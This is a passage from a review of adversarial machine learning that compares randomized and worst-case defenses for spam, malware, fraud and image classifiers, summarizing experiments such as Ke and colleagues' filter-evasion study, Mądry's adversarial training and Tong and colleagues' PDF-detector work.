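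Once the preferences are estimated, both the expected number of inspections and an attacker's expected gain from sending any given input are linear in these probabilities. The learner can therefore find the best probabilities with a linear program. However, the program has one unknown for every possible input, so it quickly becomes too large to solve, as the full SMA program does.

To shrink the program, Li and Vorobeychik wrote q as a weighted sum of a small number of parity functions. A parity function equals 1 if an email contains an even number of the words in a chosen set and −1 if it contains an odd number. For "free" and "meeting", it separates emails with both words or neither from emails with just one. A weighted sum of all 2ⁿ parity functions can reproduce any q exactly, but approximating q with a few leaves the program with only that many unknowns. Constraint generation, which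 SMA also uses, adds the attackers' responses to the program as they become relevant. This method can set different odds for different inputs, unlike the coin toss between two classifiers.

### What noise did to human attackers

All of these attackers are algorithms, but *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion* (Ke, Li and Vorobeychik, 2016) tested randomization on people. Its 265 subjects, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk (an online marketplace for small paid jobs), completed 482 tasks. In each task, the subject had up to 20 attempts to rewrite a spam or phishing email so that it passed a hidden filter while staying close to the original. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier with 500 words as features. In some tasks, chosen at random, the experimenters flipped the filter's output 10% of the time. Subjects earned between $1 and $5 per task, depending on their best score.

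The mean score was 26.87 without noise and 20.29 with it. The filter blocked 77% of submissions without noise and 82% with it, and this gap appeared to widen as subjects gained experience. The effect on subjects' skill was larger than these percentages suggest. If their emails had been equally good in both conditions, flipping 10% of the outputs would have lowered the share blocked to about 72%, because most flips would have released a blocked email. Since the filter instead blocked 82%, it would have blocked about 90% of the noisy group's emails without the flips. In Ke and colleagues' regression, each earlier flip multiplied the odds of failure on later attempts by about 1.5.

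The subjects did not know about the noise, however. One who did could have exploited it by submitting the original email repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of a flip, the chance of at least one perfect score in the 15 attempts that counted would have been about 79%. A spammer who sends a million copies would not need to rewrite anything, since about 100,000 would arrive. The noise also hurts honest users. Ke and colleagues' filter was about 91% accurate, and flipping a tenth of its decisions would reduce that to about 83%. They acknowledged that designers must weigh this loss against the gain in robustness, but still recommended a small amount of noise.

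The experiment also bears on Li and Vorobeychik's warning against dropping features. Subjects found the filter harder to evade when it used more of an email's words as features. In the regression, a ten-percentage-point increase in this coverage roughly doubled the odds that the filter would block a submission. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on noise, because coverage varied only among the experiment's ten emails, which also differed in other ways.

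Substitution was common, but synonyms accounted for less than 3% of edits, while changes of one or two letters made up over 45%. Some of these small changes may have been accidental, since many short words differ by only a letter or two, but over 22% of the two-letter changes produced strings not in the dictionary. A list of misspellings would have covered far more of this group's edits than a thesaurus. A scoring rule that did not penalize substitutions raised the mean score from 24.02 to 30.06 without noise, but only from 19.98 to 20.58 with it.

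Ke and colleagues used paid volunteers because they could not recruit enough spammers. They cited evidence that Mechanical Turk experiments often give the same results as laboratory ones, but this doesn't show that volunteers behave like spammers. A professional spammer has months to probe a filter, can share findings with others and stands to earn more than the $5 offered in the experiment. The experiment shows that noise confuses people who are new to the task, but noise may not confuse experienced attackers for long.

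### When attackers weigh reward against risk

Other researchers found that the defender's best odds are often something other than 50–50 or all-or-nothing. In their models, attackers can settle for a less profitable attack to lower the risk of detection. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) considers a detector that raises an alarm when activity, such as the number of password guesses per second, crosses a threshold. An attacker can stay just below a fixed threshold, but if the threshold is random, every increase in intensity is riskier. In one solution, the defender kept its usual threshold 54% of the time, and the attacker cut the attack's intensity by more than half because the threshold was sometimes lower.

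Across 34 other detector performance curves, committing to the best random thresholds lowered the defender's costs by 5 to 20% compared with the best fixed threshold, and by 15% on average. These savings account for false alarms, whose costs the authors assumed. The assumption matters because one of the lower thresholds, which the defender used 13.5% of the time, flagged almost 80% of harmless activity.

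Dritsoula and colleagues showed why such graded odds arise. Their attacker receives a reward R from an attack even if the defender detects it, but then loses a fixed amount c. At equilibrium, the attacker must be indifferent among the attacks it uses, so R minus c times the probability of detection must be the same for all of them. With c = 10, an attack that earns 2 more must have a detection probability 0.2 higher. The defender can achieve this by randomizing only over classifiers that set a threshold on the attacker's reward. But Dritsoula and colleagues pointed out that their model does not fit spam filtering, because a blocked email earns the spammer nothing.

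That model also requires the defender to know the attacker's payoffs. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, dropped this assumption and allowed several types of attacker with different aims. For each type, the defender sets a cap G on the attacker's expected gain. If an attack brings the attacker u when it goes undetected and costs it d when it is detected, the probability of detection must be at least

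(u − G) / (u + d)

When the types require different probabilities, the defender uses the highest. The strategy is therefore determined by one number per type, however many features there are. Roussillon and Loiseau illustrated this with 284,807 card transactions, using only the amount of each payment and a fraudster who gains that amount if undetected and nothing otherwise. At the lowest false-alarm cost they plotted, the bank flagged €700 payments about 90% of the time, limiting the fraudster's expected gain to about €70. At the highest, it flagged them about 10% of the time, and the limit rose to about €630.

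Their method can use labeled data to learn how common each type is. But the defender still has to list the possible types and know what each one stands to gain, so it is uncertain only about which type it faces.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extended the case for randomizing to applicants who alter their details to win a loan or a university place. They observed that the best mixture is never worse than the best single classifier, because using one classifier all the time is a permitted mixture. A mixture can also deter gaming altogether. Suppose acceptance is worth 2 to an applicant and fooling a single classifier costs 1.5. If only that classifier is used, the applicant will fool it. If two classifiers are used equally often, fooling one is worth only 1 on average, so an applicant who cannot fool both for less than 2 will not try. Vorobeychik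 and Li's model does not capture this effect because its attacks cost nothing. On three data sets, mixtures of two decision trees (classifiers that ask a series of yes-or-no questions) beat the best single tree when gaming costs were in a middle range. Using more than two trees added little.

### What the learner can afford to reveal

A learner that randomizes needs to hide only the current draw, not the classifiers or the odds. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), which is about choosing which security alerts to investigate, assumes that the attacker knows the randomized policy and every past inspection but not the next one. Hiding a fixed classifier offers less lasting protection. Geary and Gouk found that it can work better than randomizing while applicants act alone, but that it loses this advantage once they pool a few observations. The reverse-engineering theorem also supports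 this conclusion, since more data improves the copy of a fixed classifier without limit, while the copy of a randomized one always has some error.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured what a defender loses by disclosing whether its model was trained or modified to resist attacks. They studied image classifiers and attackers who make changes to an image that people cannot see. The attacker tunes these changes on a substitute model and then sends the image to the target. In tests of nine attacks on a total of 181 models, attacks generally worked better when both the substitute and the target had been made resistant, or neither had. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and data set, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points.

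Even this small increase in error comes more from giving up randomization than from openness. Fenaux and colleagues assumed that a defender who discloses its choice must use the same kind of model every time. For one attack on the ImageNet collection of photographs, a defender who always used a protected model had an error rate of 36.41%, compared with 36.07% for one who secretly used an unprotected model 21.53% of the time. But at those odds, the attacker does equally well with either substitute, so the defender could announce the odds and still get 36.07%, as long as it hid which model it was using for a given image.

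Tests can also make randomized defenses look stronger than they are. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) examines defenses that use an image generator to clean up a picture before classifying it, a process that involves random noise. The paper splits the measured robustness into a part that remains when the attacker and the defender use the same random draws and a part that exists only because randomness makes effective attacks harder to find. A better search for attacks could remove some of the second part.

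## Choosing between a modeled attacker and the worst case

Most of the defenses described so far depend on an estimate of what the attacker wants and is able to do. Deep-learning researchers usually skip that estimate. They define a set of changes an attacker could make to any input, then train the classifier against the most harmful one. This approach, called worst-case robustness, became popular through work on images. A neural network that recognizes photographs almost perfectly can mislabel one after changes too small for a person to see. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

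### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the approach its standard form. Their learner chooses the network's parameters θ to solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

where x is an image, y is its correct label, L is the loss and S is the set of allowed changes δ. S is usually a norm ball, which contains every change up to a given size. The ℓ1 norm measures size by adding up the changes to all features, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature. Mądry and colleagues used ℓ∞, so their attacker could alter every pixel, but none by more than ε.

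They approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack starts at a random point in the ball, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that goes past the limit, and repeats. Adversarial training runs the attack on each batch of training images and updates the network on the altered images.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range. The trained network labeled 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the limit was 8 of 255 brightness levels. The network labeled 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 45.8% under the strongest attack. Ordinary training had reached 95.2% on unaltered photographs, so training for robustness lowered that accuracy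 by about eight points.

If the loss is small for every change in S, no change in S can fool the network. But PGD only searches for the worst change and could miss it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and always got similar losses. This suggests that better attacks are hard to find by the same method, but doesn't prove that none exist.

### How the two approaches differ

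In both approaches, the learner moves first and trains on attacks generated against its current classifier. RAD keeps every attack it generates, while adversarial training generates new ones for each update. The approaches differ more in the kind of attacker they assume.

| | Li–Vorobeychik game | Worst-case robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs attacked | Malicious ones | All |
| Attacker's aim | Get past the classifier at low cost | Maximize the learner's loss |
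| Can the attacker give up? | Yes, if evasion exceeds the cost budget | No |
| Limit on changes | A cost function meant to reflect the attacker's losses | Usually a norm ball of the same size for every input |

The choice of inputs can determine whether a good classifier exists. In the earlier four-word example, the spam email contained "free", "winner" and "prize", and the colleague's email contained "free" and "meeting". Weights of 2 for "free", "winner" and "prize" and −3 for "meeting" reduced the adversarial risk (the loss after the spammer has responded) to 0. But a worst-case attacker who can make two changes to either email can turn both into "free, winner, meeting", so every filter must get at least one of them wrong. The combined hinge loss is then at least 2 for any weights. A filter that gives every word a weight of 0 and lets everything through has a loss of exactly 2, so worst-case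 training cannot find a useful filter with a lower loss than this one.

Assuming an attack on every input makes more sense for road signs than for spam. Road signs have no malicious class, and a vandal might want any sign misread, whereas legitimate senders don't rewrite their emails to look like spam. A learner can keep the min-max objective and apply it only to malicious inputs, as Vorobeychik noted in his 2023 overview.

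The spammer's option of giving up matters less, but it also changes the loss. If the learner halves the four weights, the spam email scores 3, and the best two-change attack lowers its score to 0.5. The filter still blocks the email, so the spammer in the game gives up and sends the original, which adds no loss. The worst-case attacker makes the changes anyway, because they raise the learner's hinge loss from 0 to 0.5.

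### How much the zero-sum assumption matters

In 2023, Vorobeychik defended the zero-sum assumption partly by pointing out that adversarial training, like RAD, works with any model of the attacker. This is a good defense of the training procedure but not of the min-max objective, because a learner who trains on the responses of a cost-conscious spammer is no longer preparing for the worst case.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, raised a different objection. Training algorithms cannot easily minimize the error rate itself, because it jumps when a predicted label changes. They instead minimize a smooth loss that is never lower than the error, such as cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label). Minimizing this upper bound is sound for the learner because it also limits the error,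 but maximizing it is not sound for the attacker, because the bound can rise without causing an error.

Suppose a network chooses among ten labels. One change to an image leaves the correct label with a probability of 0.11 and every other label with 0.10 or less. Another gives the correct label 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51. The cross-entropy is 2.21 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so an attacker who maximizes it picks the first change, even though only the second makes the network misclassify the image.

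For each wrong label, Robey and colleagues' attacker instead looks for the change that most raises that label's score relative to the correct one, then uses the most successful of these changes. The learner still minimizes cross-entropy. In their CIFAR-10 tests, standard adversarial training reached 46.7% accuracy under a PGD attack at its best point, then fell to 39.9% by the end of training. Their method fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%. Under a stronger attack, the two were almost equal at their best points, at 44.4% and 44.3%. The benefit is therefore mostly that accuracy holds up through the end of training. A developer who stops standard training at its best point gets much the same result without running a separate attack for every wrong label.

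This game is non-zero-sum only in a narrow sense, because the attacker still wants errors, can alter every image, and faces no penalty for changes inside the norm ball. The flaw also doesn't affect a spam filter trained with cross-entropy, because with two labels, raising the cross-entropy always raises the wrong label's relative score. Robey (2024) restated the argument in a doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, and also proposed a compromise between average and worst-case performance there.

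Vorobeychik was more critical of the norms. Early security papers mostly used ℓ1 or ℓ2, while vision papers use ℓ2 or ℓ∞, and he attributed the difference more to research conventions than to any analysis of threats. Vision researchers had a practical reason to use small norm balls, because they made it easy to produce invisible noise, but a malware author doesn't need the changes to be invisible.

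### Applicants who adjust to a selection rule

In strategic classification, an applicant with features x whom the rule f would reject looks for a change δ, perhaps by paying for test preparation, such that

f(x + δ) = 1 and c(δ) ≤ ε

People in strategic classification face the same problem as the spammer, except that they want to be classified as "accepted" rather than "benign". Vorobeychik argued that strategic and adversarial classification differ mainly in their researchers' habits, and he found surprisingly little exchange of methods between the two fields. Researchers in strategic classification often use linear costs, or the cost max(0, v·δ), where v is a known list of weights and δ is the change in features, because these can give the best classifier in closed form.

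He did grant two substantive differences. One is scarcity. A college with k places has to rank its applicants, so applicant i's payoff is

1 if i ranks in the top k, and 0 otherwise, minus c(δᵢ)

The score needed to win a place now depends on what the other applicants do, so these applicants, unlike the spammers, are also competing with each other.

The other difference is that a college may want a rule that gives nobody a reason to lie. Under the revelation principle, a general result in economics, any outcome that a rule can achieve can also be achieved by a rule of this kind. Vorobeychik cited work by Zhang and Conitzer showing that this holds in strategic classification only if misreporting is transitive, meaning that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can also pass for C.

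This condition fails when there is a limit on how much people can lie. Suppose applicants can inflate a test score by at most 10 points, and the college wants to admit everyone whose true score is 80 or more. It can require a reported score of 90, which applicants with a true 80 can reach by exaggerating and those with a true 79 cannot. No rule that leads applicants to report their true scores gives the same result, because if the college accepted a reported 80, applicants with a true 70 would report it.

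### Attacks on working PDF files

Both approaches usually describe attacks as changes to a list of numbers, but a real attacker has to change an actual object. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong, Li, Vorobeychik and colleagues tested whether training a classifier against changes to the numbers also protects it against changes to the object. They studied four detectors of malicious PDFs: SL2013 and Hidost, which use a file's internal structure, and two versions of PDFRate, which use its content and metadata.

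The main realizable attack was EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF. It runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, to check that the file still behaves maliciously. Tong and colleagues retrained each detector with RAD, once using EvadeML and once using a simulated attacker who changes features directly. For a malicious file x_M, this attacker minimizes

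f(x) + λ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x_M,ᵢ)²

where f(x) is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets the price of changes. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files that they had not used in retraining, and counted how often it failed to find an evasion.

Simulated attackers can make changes that would stop a real malicious file from working, such as removing the object that launches its code. Tong and colleagues therefore identified conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the attack. They found only eight among SL2013's 6,087 features and seven among Hidost's 961. They then ran another round of retraining in which the simulated attacker could not change these features.

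| Detector | Original | Retrained on simulated attacks | Same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | Not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, binary features | 100% | 100% | 100% | No retraining needed |

The simulated attacker was good enough for PDFRate without any changes, but for the structural detectors it was a poor substitute for the real one until the researchers held a handful of features constant. Differences of a few points mean little with 100 test files, but the gap between 62% and 96% is much too large to be chance.

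Ordinary feature selection would not have found the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues trained a sparse linear classifier that kept eight of SL2013's features, only three of the eight were conserved. Expert judgment was also unreliable, since fixing only the JavaScript-related features gave 100% robustness for SL2013 but 53% for Hidost.

EvadeML retraining often failed against other attacks, even though it looks like the best option in the table. In most tests, the EvadeML-trained detectors missed every file altered by MalGAN, which uses neural networks to decide which features to add to a malicious file. MalGAN never evaded the detectors trained on simulated attacks with conserved features fixed. Another attack disguised names such as "JavaScript" by writing them in hexadecimal code. It completely defeated a PDFRate classifier that used only the conserved features, but a version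 that used all features and was trained with the conserved ones fixed still caught 98% of the files. An exact model of one attacker therefore gave less general protection than a rough model with a few realistic constraints.

### A less favorable result on Android

Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) used a similar design on Android malware in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*. Chen Hajaj worked on both this paper and the PDF study. Retraining on simulated attacks failed most clearly with MaMaDroid, a detector that measures how often an app's code passes from one group of functions to another. The real attack moves pieces of code around inside the app. In a version of MaMaDroid that labels each app like its most similar training example, retraining on one simulated attack gave 0% robustness and retraining on another gave 41%, while retraining on the real attack gave 80%. With a random forest,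 the model that MaMaDroid's developers favored, retraining on either simulated attack gave 0% and retraining on the real attack gave 77%.

These numbers reflect the particular simulations as much as the general approach. The real attack moves code, which raises some of MaMaDroid's features while lowering others. One simulated attack adjusted a single feature at a time in steps of 0.01, and the other pushed randomly chosen features to their extremes. Neither resembles the real attack, and Berger and colleagues did not try anything like conserved features.

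The results for Drebin, a detector that checks for particular permissions and commands, were more mixed. Against an attack that encrypts text in the code, the original detector was 80% robust, retraining on simulated attacks gave 78% or 85%, and retraining on the real attack gave 92%. For a neural network with the same features, none of the retraining made much difference. But when the attack disguised permission requests, retraining on one simulated attack lowered the network's robustness from 61% to 50%, while retraining on the real attack raised it to 88%.

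Berger and colleagues also found that the benefits of retraining carried over between real attacks more than Tong and colleagues had found. Retraining Drebin on one attack usually helped against the others, especially those that altered the same part of an app. But training the neural network on either code attack made it five to seven points worse against the permission attacks. Training on a real attack is a good choice if the next attack will resemble it, but the defender often can't know whether it will.

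### Stickers and eyeglass frames

Images allow a direct test of the norm ball. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) studies attackers who wear patterned eyeglass frames to fool face recognition or put stickers on stop signs. These attacks heavily change a small area of the image, while an ℓ∞ attacker changes the whole image slightly.

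The best adversarially trained network recognized fewer than 40% of faces under strong versions of the eyeglass attack, and fewer than 70% even without an attack. On stop signs, the best result under strong attacks was below 50%. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer, correctly classified slightly over 60% of the signs but less than 20% of the faces.

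Wu and colleagues replaced the norm ball with a rectangle that the attacker can place anywhere and fill with almost any pattern. To save time, they searched for the most damaging position with a plain gray rectangle, then used PGD to design the pattern inside it. Training on these attacks raised accuracy on attacked stop signs to over 90%. The network still recognized every unaltered stop sign and about 95% of all road signs. This kind of training also gave much more robustness to the eyeglass attack, although the frames are not rectangular.

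The training kept the min-max objective and changed only the set of allowed changes to the image, so the earlier failures point to a problem with the norm ball, not with preparing for the worst case. The evidence is limited because Wu and colleagues added the glasses and stickers digitally and used only 40 stop signs. Attackers with real stickers would also have to cope with printing, lighting and viewing angles, which should make their task harder.

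### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Some methods certify a prediction by proving that no change to the input smaller than a given radius can alter the prediction. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that these certificates do not yet provide security. A certificate shows that a label is stable but does not show that it is correct. A classifier that gives every input the same label would receive a certificate for all of them. If an attacker has already altered a malicious input so that the classifier confidently calls it benign, the altered input can also receive a certificate.

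Certificates also depend on the norm. For an input with d features, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r rules out ℓ∞ attacks only up to r/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so on a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers changes of up to 0.018 per value, while Mądry and colleagues' attacker could change each value by up to 0.031. A spam filter with a certificate against any two word changes would have the same problem, because a spammer who swaps four words for synonyms removes four words and adds four, which makes eight changes.

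Cullen and colleagues considered the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none, and answered that users may mistake it for full protection and neglect other defenses. Their objection is mainly to how researchers present certificates, and the mathematics still holds. A learner with a labeled set of malicious files can count how many the detector both blocks and certifies. No attacker who stays within the certified radius can get those files past the detector. The PDF and sticker experiments suggest that the harder problem is finding a radius and a norm that real attackers stay within.

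### Which assumption is safer

The worst case is the safer assumption when it is unknown who will attack or what they want, or when any kind of misclassification could benefit someone. Road sign recognition and face recognition are examples. The set of allowed changes must still include the changes attackers can really make, and the rectangle captured these far better than the norm ball.

A modeled attacker is a better choice than the worst case when only attackers adapt their inputs and false positives do serious harm, as in spam and malware detection. Protecting honest inputs against changes that nobody will make lowers the learner's accuracy elsewhere. The model is easiest to trust when the learner can check which changes leave an attack working, as Tong and colleagues did with a sandbox. If that isn't possible, somewhat overestimating the attacker is a reasonable precaution for malicious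 inputs, as long as the learner tracks false positives.

Training against an overly powerful attacker usually makes a classifier perform poorly on ordinary inputs. When Wu and colleagues trained stop-sign classifiers against ℓ∞ changes of up to 32 brightness levels, the classifiers mislabeled more than 90% of unaltered signs. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could give every image the same label, so a developer might try a larger network before weakening the attacker.

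It is harder to notice when a defense models the wrong kind of attacker. After SL2013 was retrained on simulated attacks, it still separated ordinary malicious and benign files almost perfectly, but EvadeML evaded it 38% of the time. The problem appears only when the classifier is tested on an attack it was not trained on. To find the cause, Wu and colleagues also tested their networks on the norm-ball attacks used in training. The networks resisted these much better, which suggested that the weakness came from a mismatch between the training and test attacks, not from a failure of training.

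An attacker that is too weak can make the results look excellent. Robey and colleagues trained one network on an attack that takes a single large step instead of PGD's many small ones. By the end of training, the network correctly labeled 94% of images under that attack and 75% of unaltered images. Under a stronger attack, it got none right. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern and explained that single-step attacks produce such a narrow range of altered images that a network can learn to recognize them.
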